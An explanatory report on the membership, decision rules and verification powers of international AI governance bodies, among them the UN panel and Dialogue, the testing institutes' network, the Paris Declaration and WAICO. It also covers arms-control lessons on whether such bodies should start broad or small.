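# Membership, voting and verification in international bodies that govern AI

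## What do international AI bodies do, and what does verification mean?

An international AI body is a standing organisation, panel, network or forum through which several states work together on artificial intelligence (AI). Most are a year or two old. The United Nations (UN) created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI in August 2025, and ten institutes and government offices that test AI systems have worked as a network since 2024. Others outside the UN include the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. People who design such bodies borrow heavily from older ones that deal with nuclear energy, chemical weapons and the climate.

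Governments have two main reasons to act together on AI. The first is that AI products and the harm they do cross borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that a state that regulates its own developers well is therefore still exposed to developers elsewhere. The second is that a government may refuse to restrain its companies unless it can see that its rivals are restraining theirs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, considers verification central to that problem.

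### Models, chips and data centres

Most proposals for international rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warned that competition over such models could turn into an arms race. Because models keep improving, a rule written for this year's best models will soon cover ordinary ones unless someone updates it.

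A developer makes a model in a training run, in which computers work through a huge body of data for weeks or months and repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone who holds the finished file can copy it, which is one reason many proposals try to catch a dangerous model before or during training.

Compute means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, or the hardware that supplies it. Engineers count it in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips take about 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and half as many chips take about 58.

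AI chips are processors built for this kind of arithmetic, and they far outperform other hardware at it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) builds its schemes around chips because they are physical objects, while data and algorithms, the other crucial inputs, are much harder to control.

Data centres are buildings that house the chips and the power supply, cooling and cabling that let thousands of chips work on one job. Large ones are hard to hide. A state can use satellites and intelligence services to get a rough idea of what its rivals are building, but it cannot reliably learn from them which computations run inside.

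### Five kinds of body

A scientific panel gathers experts to establish what is known. The UN's version, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The UN General Assembly created the panel through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The members synthesise existing research, and the resolution gives them no power to obtain data that companies or governments keep private. The panel's best-known forerunner is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

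The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments meet for talks. It lasts at most two days a year and ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in 2026. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs reported that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

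Networks of technical institutes work on measurement. The main one is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it finished its first guidance for outside evaluators in 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what the guidance covers: how to choose tests, how to make two evaluators' results comparable, and how to draw out a model's full abilities so that a weak test does not make the model look harmless.

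A treaty organisation is founded on an agreement that binds the states that join it, and it has bodies that make decisions on their behalf. In the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), for example, the 193 member states meet in a conference, which elects a council of 41. No comparable organisation exists for frontier AI, although Ho and colleagues outlined an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance.

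An inspectorate is a staff that visits sites, takes measurements and reports what it finds. Inspectorates usually sit inside treaty organisations, as at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but some treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, have no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to each other's missile sites under treaties that set up no autonomous organisation, as *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains.

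This list leaves out bodies that would build or share AI. Ho and colleagues propose two, a partnership to spread access to advanced systems and a joint project for safety research. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify most agreements to pool resources, because a joint institution usually shows its members how it uses their contributions. Rules about what each state does at home are harder to verify.

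### Members, decisions and powers

Every international body that governs AI must settle who its members are, how they decide, and what it may require of them. A soft mandate lets a body study, report, advise or convene, but not bind its members. A hard mandate gives it legal power to bind them, for example by demanding information, entering sites or ordering remedies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) places the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes at the hard end, under the label "hard law, hard verification".

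A mandate can be strong in one respect and weak in another. The IAEA can inspect, but it cannot impose sanctions on a state that breaks the rules. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA reports to its board, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

The three choices constrain one another, as the UN panel shows. Every UN member had a seat in the negotiations, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. A resolution that must pass without a vote can contain only what no government is prepared to fight over. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the negotiations in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and a larger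 part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree, so they settled for a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would set its own rules of procedure. The panel's mandate was soft and excluded military AI.

The decision rule changed in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 appointments to the AI panel. The Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with two abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American complaint of a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote allowed the appointments to go ahead despite that objection, but it could not make the United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, cooperate with the panel. The panel has no power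 to compel cooperation either. A smaller group of like-minded states might have agreed on a stronger mandate, but that mandate would have bound only those states.

### One commitment, from notice to penalty

Suppose a group of states agrees that any government whose developers plan a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations must tell the other members 30 days ahead. Arms controllers call this a notification. The rule does not forbid large runs and is about as modest as a rule on frontier AI can be, but checking compliance still involves three separate activities.

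Monitoring is collecting information about what members do. Here it would start with the notices, then extend to satellite images, electricity use and visits to count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how to reduce this work by setting aside data centres whose chips are too few or of the wrong type for a large training run. With the chips assumed above, a site that holds 1,000 of them would need almost eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so inspectors might reasonably ignore it. The same paper notes that this shortcut is weaker if developers can link many small sites into one training run. A hundred such sites could together finish in about a month, plus any time lost to inefficiency.

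Verification is judging from evidence whether a member keeps a stated commitment. Suppose monitoring shows 100,000 chips in one country working at full capacity for five weeks, and the government gave no notice. The chips may have been used for one forbidden run, but they may equally have been used for a dozen smaller ones or to answer customers' questions. Power use would be much the same in each case, so someone has to weigh the government's explanation against logs, samples of the work or other evidence it will share.

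The judgement has two parts, which nuclear inspectors call correctness and completeness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies both terms to AI. A notice is correct if it describes the run accurately, and a country's notices are complete if they cover every large run. Completeness is much harder to verify, because it means showing that no unreported large run took place anywhere in the country.

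Who judges compliance is a separate question from who collects the data. Under the US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties, the two sides exchanged data and hosted each other's inspectors, then each decided for itself whether the other had complied. Podvig and Woolf found that such assessments are "almost always a matter of judgment", and that politics can decide them when the data are ambiguous.

Enforcement is the response to a finding that a member has broken a commitment. In the example, the other states might ask for an explanation, publish the finding, suspend the offender's voting rights or stop selling it chips. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook on verification from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London research centre, uses the word more narrowly, for coercion that only the UN Security Council may order. It also recommends sorting breaches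 before responding to them. It is a breach when a developer's run accidentally grows past the limit and its government gives notice a week late, and also when a government deliberately hides a run, but treating the two alike would soon wreck the agreement.

Imperfect verification can still be useful. A government considering a secret training run cannot know which combination of images, power records and chip counts would expose it, and the handbook regards this uncertainty as a deterrent. Verification also gives honest members a recognised way to show that they have kept their word. However, it does little against a state that does not mind being caught, and it cannot cover states that never joined.

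Writers on AI use "verification" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Harack and colleagues use it for any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, uses it in much the same way. The UN advisers' brief, as summarized in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, uses it for independent confirmation of an AI system's properties: how its developer trained it, what it can do, and whether anyone tested its safety properly. The two senses overlap when a treaty commitment concerns such a property. But a laboratory could confirm every claim a company makes about one model without learning whether the company's home state has another, undeclared model.

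### The right to decide and the power to convince

An international body has political legitimacy when its members accept its right to decide, and technical credibility when members with conflicting interests accept its factual findings. According to Oweke, governments grant legitimacy to institutions that represent them and respond to their priorities, while credibility comes from rigorous methods and the freedom to report evidence that governments dislike. The two can conflict, since the involvement that reassures governments may make the science look political.

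The February 2026 vote drew both kinds of objection. The United States rejected the panel's mandate months before the panel had published any findings, so its objection concerned the right to decide. Ukraine supported creating the panel but abstained over credibility, because it saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert whom Russia had nominated.

An international body can have accepted authority without a means of verification, or the reverse. States accept the Biological Weapons Convention and attend its review conferences, but it has no formal process for inspection, and the world learned of the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme from defectors. The network of AI institutes is closer to the opposite case. A government may trust a foreign institute's measurement of a model but reject the idea that the institute should decide whether the model goes on sale. It is uncertain how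 far rivals would trust each other's measurements, since neither China nor Russia belongs to the network.

It is an open question whether a body needs inspections or binding powers to have technical credibility across divided members. Wasil and colleagues lean towards yes. From five security agreements, they conclude that inspection and monitoring powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical bodies, that the lack of them weakened the biological convention, and that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification. The IPCC is a counterexample. It has neither inspectors nor binding powers, yet *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits it with helping to build a global consensus on climate change and offers it, alongside the IAEA, as a model for AI.

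Comparing the IPCC with nuclear inspectors is not quite fair, because they establish different kinds of facts. IPCC authors assess published research, which a doubtful government can have its own scientists check. Nuclear inspectors report on things that the inspected state may want to hide. An AI body might have to establish both what frontier models in general can do and what a particular developer did last month in a particular data centre.

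## Who belongs to the AI bodies that exist today?

The UN's Global Dialogue is the only international AI body with a seat for both the United States and China. No international AI body can yet send inspectors into a data centre or demand a developer's records.

The table compares six arrangements as they stood in late 2026. Section 1 introduced the Global Dialogue, the network of testing institutes and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a forum within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union (EU), has written an AI treaty that some countries outside Europe may also sign. The Paris Declaration is a pledge that governments and companies signed together in November 2026.

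| Body | Members | Main absentees | Decision rule | Power to check members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states may attend | None | No binding decisions; the co-chairs write a summary | None |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, the EU and Kenya | China, Russia | Agreement among the institutes; no binding votes | None |
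| Global Partnership on AI | 44 countries at its 2024 merger with the OECD's AI work, including the United States, India and Brazil | China, Russia | Consensus, the usual OECD practice | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Georgia and the EU; no ratifications by August 2026 | China, Russia, India | A conference of the parties, once the treaty is in force | Parties will report to the conference; no inspections |
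| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | United States, China, India; Google, Meta | None | None |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | United States, EU states, Japan, India | Consensus; failing that, two-thirds of members present and voting | None |

### The Global Dialogue and the institutes' network

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue for all UN members. A government does not have to apply, pay a fee or accept any rule about AI to take part. Companies, universities and campaign groups may attend too, but the two co-chairs come from governments, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Entry is easy, but attending commits a government to nothing. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that the UN's work on AI cannot produce binding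 law and notes that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

The network of institutes is much smaller. It began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it took a new name without the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done.

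The network is not based on a treaty, so its members have no legal obligations to each other. They run joint tests and compare methods because they find it useful. Companies are not members, but the network's work depends on them because they own most of the models worth testing. Each institute makes its own arrangements with developers, and membership does not give an institute the right to access a foreign company's model without that company's consent.

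### The Global Partnership and the European convention

Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI in 2018 and launched it in June 2020 with 15 founding members, one of them the EU. It had grown to 29 members by the time it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. The merger brought in the remaining OECD countries and raised the total to 44. The six members from outside the OECD were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

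Members of the Global Partnership on AI subscribe to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of non-binding principles from 2019. China endorsed very similar principles that year through the G20, a forum of large economies, so the principles are unlikely to be what keeps it out. The founders also committed the partnership to shared democratic values, which is a harder condition for China to meet. Industry researchers, academics and campaigners work in the partnership's expert groups, but only governments sit on its council.

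The Council of Europe's convention goes further than any of these because it would legally bind its members. Each party would have to make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, a party may apply the treaty's obligations directly or take other suitable measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It therefore leaves out much of what rival governments most want to know about each other.

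Compliance would rest on self-reporting. A party would send its first report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and further reports after that. It would also have to set up domestic oversight.

The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. Signing only declares an intention to join, and a state accepts a treaty as binding when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has agreed. Magliveras found in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a three-month waiting period. Even if five governments had ratified at once, it could not have entered into force before December 2026.

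The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights is open to the Council's members, the EU and the outside countries that helped to draft it, such as Canada, Japan and the United States. Other countries can join only once the treaty is in force and they have been invited. Every existing party must agree to the invitation, so any one of them could keep China out. In the preamble, the signatories welcome cooperation with other states that share their values (Council of Europe, *Rámcový dohovor Rady Európy o umelej inteligencii a ľudských právach*, in Slovak).

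### Companies as signatories in Paris

On 9 November 2026, government leaders and chief executives signed a joint text, which some reports called the Paris Call. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Press counts of the signatories differ slightly.

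Companies can sign the declaration in their own right, which none of the other five arrangements allows. This matters most for the United States, whose government did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so the declaration covers some of the leading American developers without the government's consent. Germany and Italy did not sign either, although the German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian company Domyn did. No Chinese company signed.

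The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promise to have ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. That leaves a large exception for companies that publish their models for anyone to download, because they cannot switch off other people's copies.

The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with their existing practices. A company that now gives evaluators very little access could keep the promise without changing anything.

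All the signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. A company's obligations therefore depend on where it operates, and it has little to comply with if the government there has no standards. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format, and they see a role for the institutes' network in making them comparable. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

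The declaration lists verification, transparency and incident reporting among the areas that urgently need results. But it creates no staff to carry out verification and no vote by which signatories could find another signatory in breach. On shared reporting of serious incidents, the signatories go no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration refers to the September call for control of frontier models but sets no limit on such models itself.

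### WAICO's members

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories.

Eight more countries signed within weeks. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Georgia and Serbia. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said on 9 November that there were 38 founding members.

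SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China accounts for more than a third of that population. It is also the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier, so a rule that bound every WAICO member would still not cover the American developers.

The countries that have not joined include the United States, every EU country, Japan, South Korea and India. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) suggests why some of them stayed out. The American government opposes AI regulation in general, and the EU has its own AI Act, which takes a different approach. India is in conflict with Pakistan, a founding member, and has looked to European law as a model. The Philippines has a dispute with China over the South China Sea. Hárs does not explain the absence of Thailand, which is on good terms with China. Hárs was guessing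 at these motives as an observer, before the agreement was public.

The 38 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization have agreed to create it, but it will not exist until the agreement takes effect. Article 15 requires three ratifications for that. China ratified first, through a one-sentence decision on 6 November by the NPC Standing Committee, the standing body of its legislature (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Two more ratifications were still needed after that.

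### The WAICO agreement, article by article

Magliveras describes the main provisions. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to widen international cooperation, to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and to deal with AI's risks together. Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is to match countries that need AI products with those that supply them, help train people, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, and encourage open-source software. It will also work with the UN and other international bodies. The list does not include checking what members' developers do.

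Article 5 creates a Council, which takes decisions and may set up subsidiary bodies, and a Secretariat, which carries out the Council's decisions. Under Article 6, the Council elects a chair at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", though Magliveras finds nothing about what the chair may do. According to SESEC, the Council may also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The United States could therefore be admitted as an observer without joining, but a company could not.

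Under Article 7, two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to act. The Council first seeks consensus and may vote only when "every effort has been exhausted". A proposal then passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it. Votes are not weighted by money or AI capability, so China's vote counts as much as Lesotho's.

At least 26 of the 38 members must attend. If only 26 attend and all vote, 18 members, slightly less than half the total, can pass a proposal. If all 38 vote, a proposal needs 26 votes, and 13 states can block it. China has no veto under this rule, but it would need only 12 allies to block a proposal.

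The same rule looks odd at the start, when WAICO may have just three members and two would be enough to hold a meeting. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then decide for the whole organisation, though only if the other state attended and abstained, because two-thirds of two votes is more than one. He is right that two governments could adopt the first decisions, which might include rules of procedure and finance that the other founding members would inherit.

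Under Article 9, the Council will set members' annual contributions on a scale modelled on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Union sorts its members into ten contribution classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also take into account how developed a country is and what it can afford.

The article also allows contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each one, and the money must not distort the organisation's aims. WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services. Companies may help to fund WAICO and do business through it, but they have no seat. Voluntary contributions could also let a rich host such as China finance much of the work, and gain influence by doing so, without having a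 larger vote.

Membership is open to all states under Article 10. The agreement sets no criteria for admission, and the Council approves applications. A country that wants to leave must give at least a year's written notice under Article 17, and it still owes any unpaid contributions.

### "No unnecessary constraints"

Three days after the signing, Sun and Zhou (2026) set out China's case for joining WAICO in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*. They described the organization as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and wrote that joining would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on its AI development.

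The word "unnecessary" allows constraints that the Council considers necessary. There are currently very few constraints of any kind, and the duty to pay is the clearest one Magliveras identifies. He thinks WAICO could later adopt binding principles without a new treaty. But its functions under Article 3 are to coordinate and build consensus. Governments that joined on a promise of few constraints would have good reason to resist more, and thirteen of them could block a proposal.

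Some critics worry that an organisation can influence governments without binding rules. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression campaign group, makes this case in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies. He argues that an organisation shapes what governments regard as normal by training officials, setting technical standards and bringing ministers together. Members could then promote China's approach, which he sees as deferring to state control of information, in older and more influential forums. He accepts that China's leadership on AI governance is still "more aspirational than impactful".

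Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, thinks WAICO may be mainly a way to bring together work that China already does with individual countries, rather than a rule-making body. China has promised AI training for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system that uses AI. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through the infrastructure and models that members adopt than through any document. Some studies have found that leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and she thinks WAICO could encourage better testing.

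Chinese laboratories already publish capable models that anyone can download and adapt, as the economist Alicia García Herrero points out in the same collection. A government need not join WAICO to use them, which weakens access to Chinese models as a reason to join. Members may still gain help with training, equipment and projects, and a say in how WAICO organises that help.

Supporters' main argument is about representation. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that AI is advancing faster than its governance and that developing countries have far too small a role in governing it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the Kazakh president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who believes WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told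 the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Hárs noted that Guterres did not explicitly endorse WAICO.

The complaint about representation has merit. Kenya was the only African country among the network's ten founders, and Senegal was the only one in the Global Partnership when it merged with the OECD's work, while WAICO has 13 African countries. Supporters such as Economic Daily also complain that AI governance is fragmented, which is less convincing because WAICO adds another separate body.

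### States with a foot in each camp

Five WAICO signatories also take part in bodies that the United States and its allies lead or have joined. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership, Kenya is in the institutes' network, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's convention. None of the nine governments that signed in Paris is among the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists.

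These overlaps make it hard to treat signing WAICO as choosing a side. Caster describes Serbia's membership as a wake-up call for Europe, and Hárs thinks Kenya and Ethiopia had little choice but to repay China for large infrastructure projects. Debt may have mattered, but Kenya also works with the British and American institutes, so it may want whatever each side will offer.

Double membership causes few problems for these states while the bodies require little of them. Georgia could face a conflict if the European convention came into force and WAICO then adopted standards that gave governments more control over information than the convention allows. It would then have to break one set of commitments or leave WAICO, which requires a year's notice.

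The rules do not completely bar the United States and China from each other's bodies. The United States could apply to join WAICO, subject to the Council's approval, but nothing in current US policy suggests that it will. To join the United States' bodies, China would need the consent of governments that have so far preferred to work without it. Both countries have seats at the Global Dialogue because they are UN members, and neither can exclude the other.

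## Should a body begin with every country or with a few?

The founders of an AI body can invite every country, as the UN did with the Global Dialogue, or begin with a few. Those few could be states that already want similar rules, or the states that hold most of the compute used for frontier models. These two groups may be quite different. A dozen governments with no frontier developers could agree on strict inspections within months, while the United States and China might need years to agree on much weaker ones.

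The first members' choices tend to last. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) gives the example of Germany and Japan, which have never managed to reverse the 1944–45 decision that left them without permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

### What rational design theory predicts

Koremenos and colleagues assume that states design institutions deliberately to solve shared problems. If so, institutions should differ because the problems differ. They use game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to derive a set of predictions, three of which concern membership.

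Membership is likely to be smaller where members have more to gain by cheating. Each extra member is one more that might cheat, and punishing a cheater can hurt members that complied. If one of three states breaks an agreement, the other two may have to suspend cooperation with each other to punish it. A small group can also limit the benefits of cooperation to members that contribute their share.

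They also expect stricter entry rules where states are unsure what others want. A demanding condition of entry discourages states that do not mean to cooperate. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, makes applicants change their domestic economic rules before they join. If joining requires nothing of a state, its membership reveals very little about its intentions.

Third, they predict a broad membership where states disagree over who gains most. Between two rivals, one side's relative gain is the other's loss. With more states, a government that does badly against one partner may do well against another, and more trades are possible.

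Frontier AI has all three problems. A secret training run might bring a large advantage, governments doubt each other's motives, and a few countries stand to collect most of the profits. There are therefore theoretical reasons for both a small body and a large one, but the theory includes no formula for weighing them.

*Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) reviewed eight case studies on security, trade and the environment that tested the predictions. The results were mostly favourable, but all three studies that examined the link between cheating and small membership contradicted it. One reason is that states rarely expel each other, so the threat of exclusion does little to deter cheating.

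Another reason to include these states, which matters more for AI, is that an agreement needs the countries where the risk starts. If German factories dump chemicals into a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement without Germany does not help the Dutch. A country with large AI data centres is in Germany's position. Three case studies cannot settle the matter, but they weaken the argument that a body should exclude the states most likely to break its rules.

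### Starting small and growing

A body can start with a few members and add more later. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that organisations that begin with a few committed members tend to end up with deeper commitments than those that begin with many. "Deeper" here means that members change their behaviour more.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning with eleven states that share a body of water, numbered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that would allow the most. If all eleven vote on a single limit by majority rule, they choose the one state 6 prefers, because state 6 is in the middle. If only states 1 to 5 form the group, state 3 is in the middle and the limit is much stricter. The group can then admit other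 states as they become willing to accept a strict limit. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume that decisions need a two-thirds majority, which would make it harder for newcomers to relax the limit later.

The history of trade agreements offers some support for starting with a few countries. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. Membership raised trade most when the organisations had the fewest members. The effect shrank as more countries joined and eventually became too small to distinguish from chance. However, the later members were different countries that joined in different decades, so the growth in membership may not be what weakened the effect.

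Gilligan thinks the supposed trade-off between breadth and depth comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. In his model, states bargain over a separate commitment for each member, so a reluctant state can join on easier terms without loosening anyone else's. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, allowed its members different levels of ozone-depleting emissions. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of the main chemicals involved.

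He also points out that GATT's founders did not keep out reluctant states. GATT began with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the market economies of the time, and soon admitted India, one of the most protectionist countries. This is consistent with the gravity-model result, since GATT could have started with a fairly broad membership and still lost strength as it grew.

### An illustration with five states

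In this invented example, five states hold all the world's frontier compute, and each will accept inspection up to some level on a scale from 1 to 10. Level 2 might mean a yearly declaration of chips and data centres, and level 8 might let inspectors enter the buildings and check records of what the chips did.

| State | Share of frontier compute | Highest level of inspection it accepts |
|---|---|---|
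| A | 50% | 2 |
| B | 30% | 3 |
| C | 10% | 8 |
| D | 5% | 9 |
| E | 5% | 10 |

Assume every member must accept the same level, so the least willing member sets it. If all five join, the level is 2 and the agreement covers all the compute. If only C, D and E join, the level rises to 8 but coverage falls to 20 per cent. A group of A and B, the two states with the most compute, would cover 80 per cent at level 2.

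Whether the group of five or the group of three is better depends on what level of checks it takes to detect a secret training run. If it takes at least level 5, the five have agreed to checks that cannot find one. The three can detect secret runs on their own territory, but four-fifths of the compute is elsewhere. If declarations at level 2 are enough, because other states can compare them with satellite images, the group of five is much more useful.

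Multiplying the level by the coverage would give the larger group a score of 200 and the smaller one 160. Those totals mean little, because level 8 on the scale isn't necessarily four times as good as level 2.

A vote would not solve the problem either. The middle preference among the five is level 8, so a majority could choose it, but A and B would then refuse to sign. Gilligan makes this objection to models that treat international agreements like votes in a parliament. A district that loses a parliamentary vote must still obey the law, whereas a state can stay out of a treaty.

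Starting small works in this example if B later accepts level 8, perhaps after seeing that inspectors in C did not leak commercial secrets. Coverage would then rise to 50 per cent without any loss of depth. If neither A nor B ever accepts level 8, coverage will stay at 20 per cent, however good the inspections are.

Gilligan's solution would let each state choose the strictest checks it is willing to accept. All five states would be covered, and C, D and E would face stricter checks than the five could agree on together. But D would have to admit inspectors while A, which has ten times as much compute, only had to fill in a form. D might refuse, since states often open their sites to inspectors only in exchange for access to a rival's.

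### Inspection in two-party and many-party treaties

Arms control offers some evidence on whether more members mean weaker inspection. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, gave about 60 people two days to analyse its database of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. One team's paper, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), found that nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight.

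A second team scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, combined six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms;
- how deeply inspectors could look;
- whether they were independent of the parties;
- whether inspections happened automatically or a state could delay or refuse them;
- the treaty's provisions on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and sensors;
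- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks covered.

In scoring verification, the team gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The three highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I with 58.69, New START with 56.84 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which is open to all states, scored 18.82. The team concluded that "Multilateral contexts produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons".

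Their explanation is political symmetry. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar weapons and similar reasons to fear cheating, and each could insist on as much access as it gave. That would favour an AI agreement between the United States and China over one among 50 countries, if the two countries saw themselves as roughly equal.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) classifies 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements by who does the inspecting. In two-party agreements, the parties ran 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, the parties ran about half and international bodies ran the rest.

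International bodies also carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which deal with suspected breaches, although they ran only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms. Their inspectors tended to have access to wider areas, while states that inspected each other could examine particular items more closely. A two-party treaty may therefore be better for counting known missiles, and an international body for investigating an accusation. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) expects that a future AI treaty with many members will need to combine existing approaches.

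These studies have serious limits. They score what treaties permit on paper, which may differ from what inspectors managed to do. Wan, Miars and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and built a tool that lets readers change them and see how the ranking shifts. Their three top treaties all involve the same two countries, so together they amount to little more than one case.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other states has the fourth-highest score, 48.82. It shows that an agreement with several parties can have strong inspections, at least when most of the inspections are of one party.

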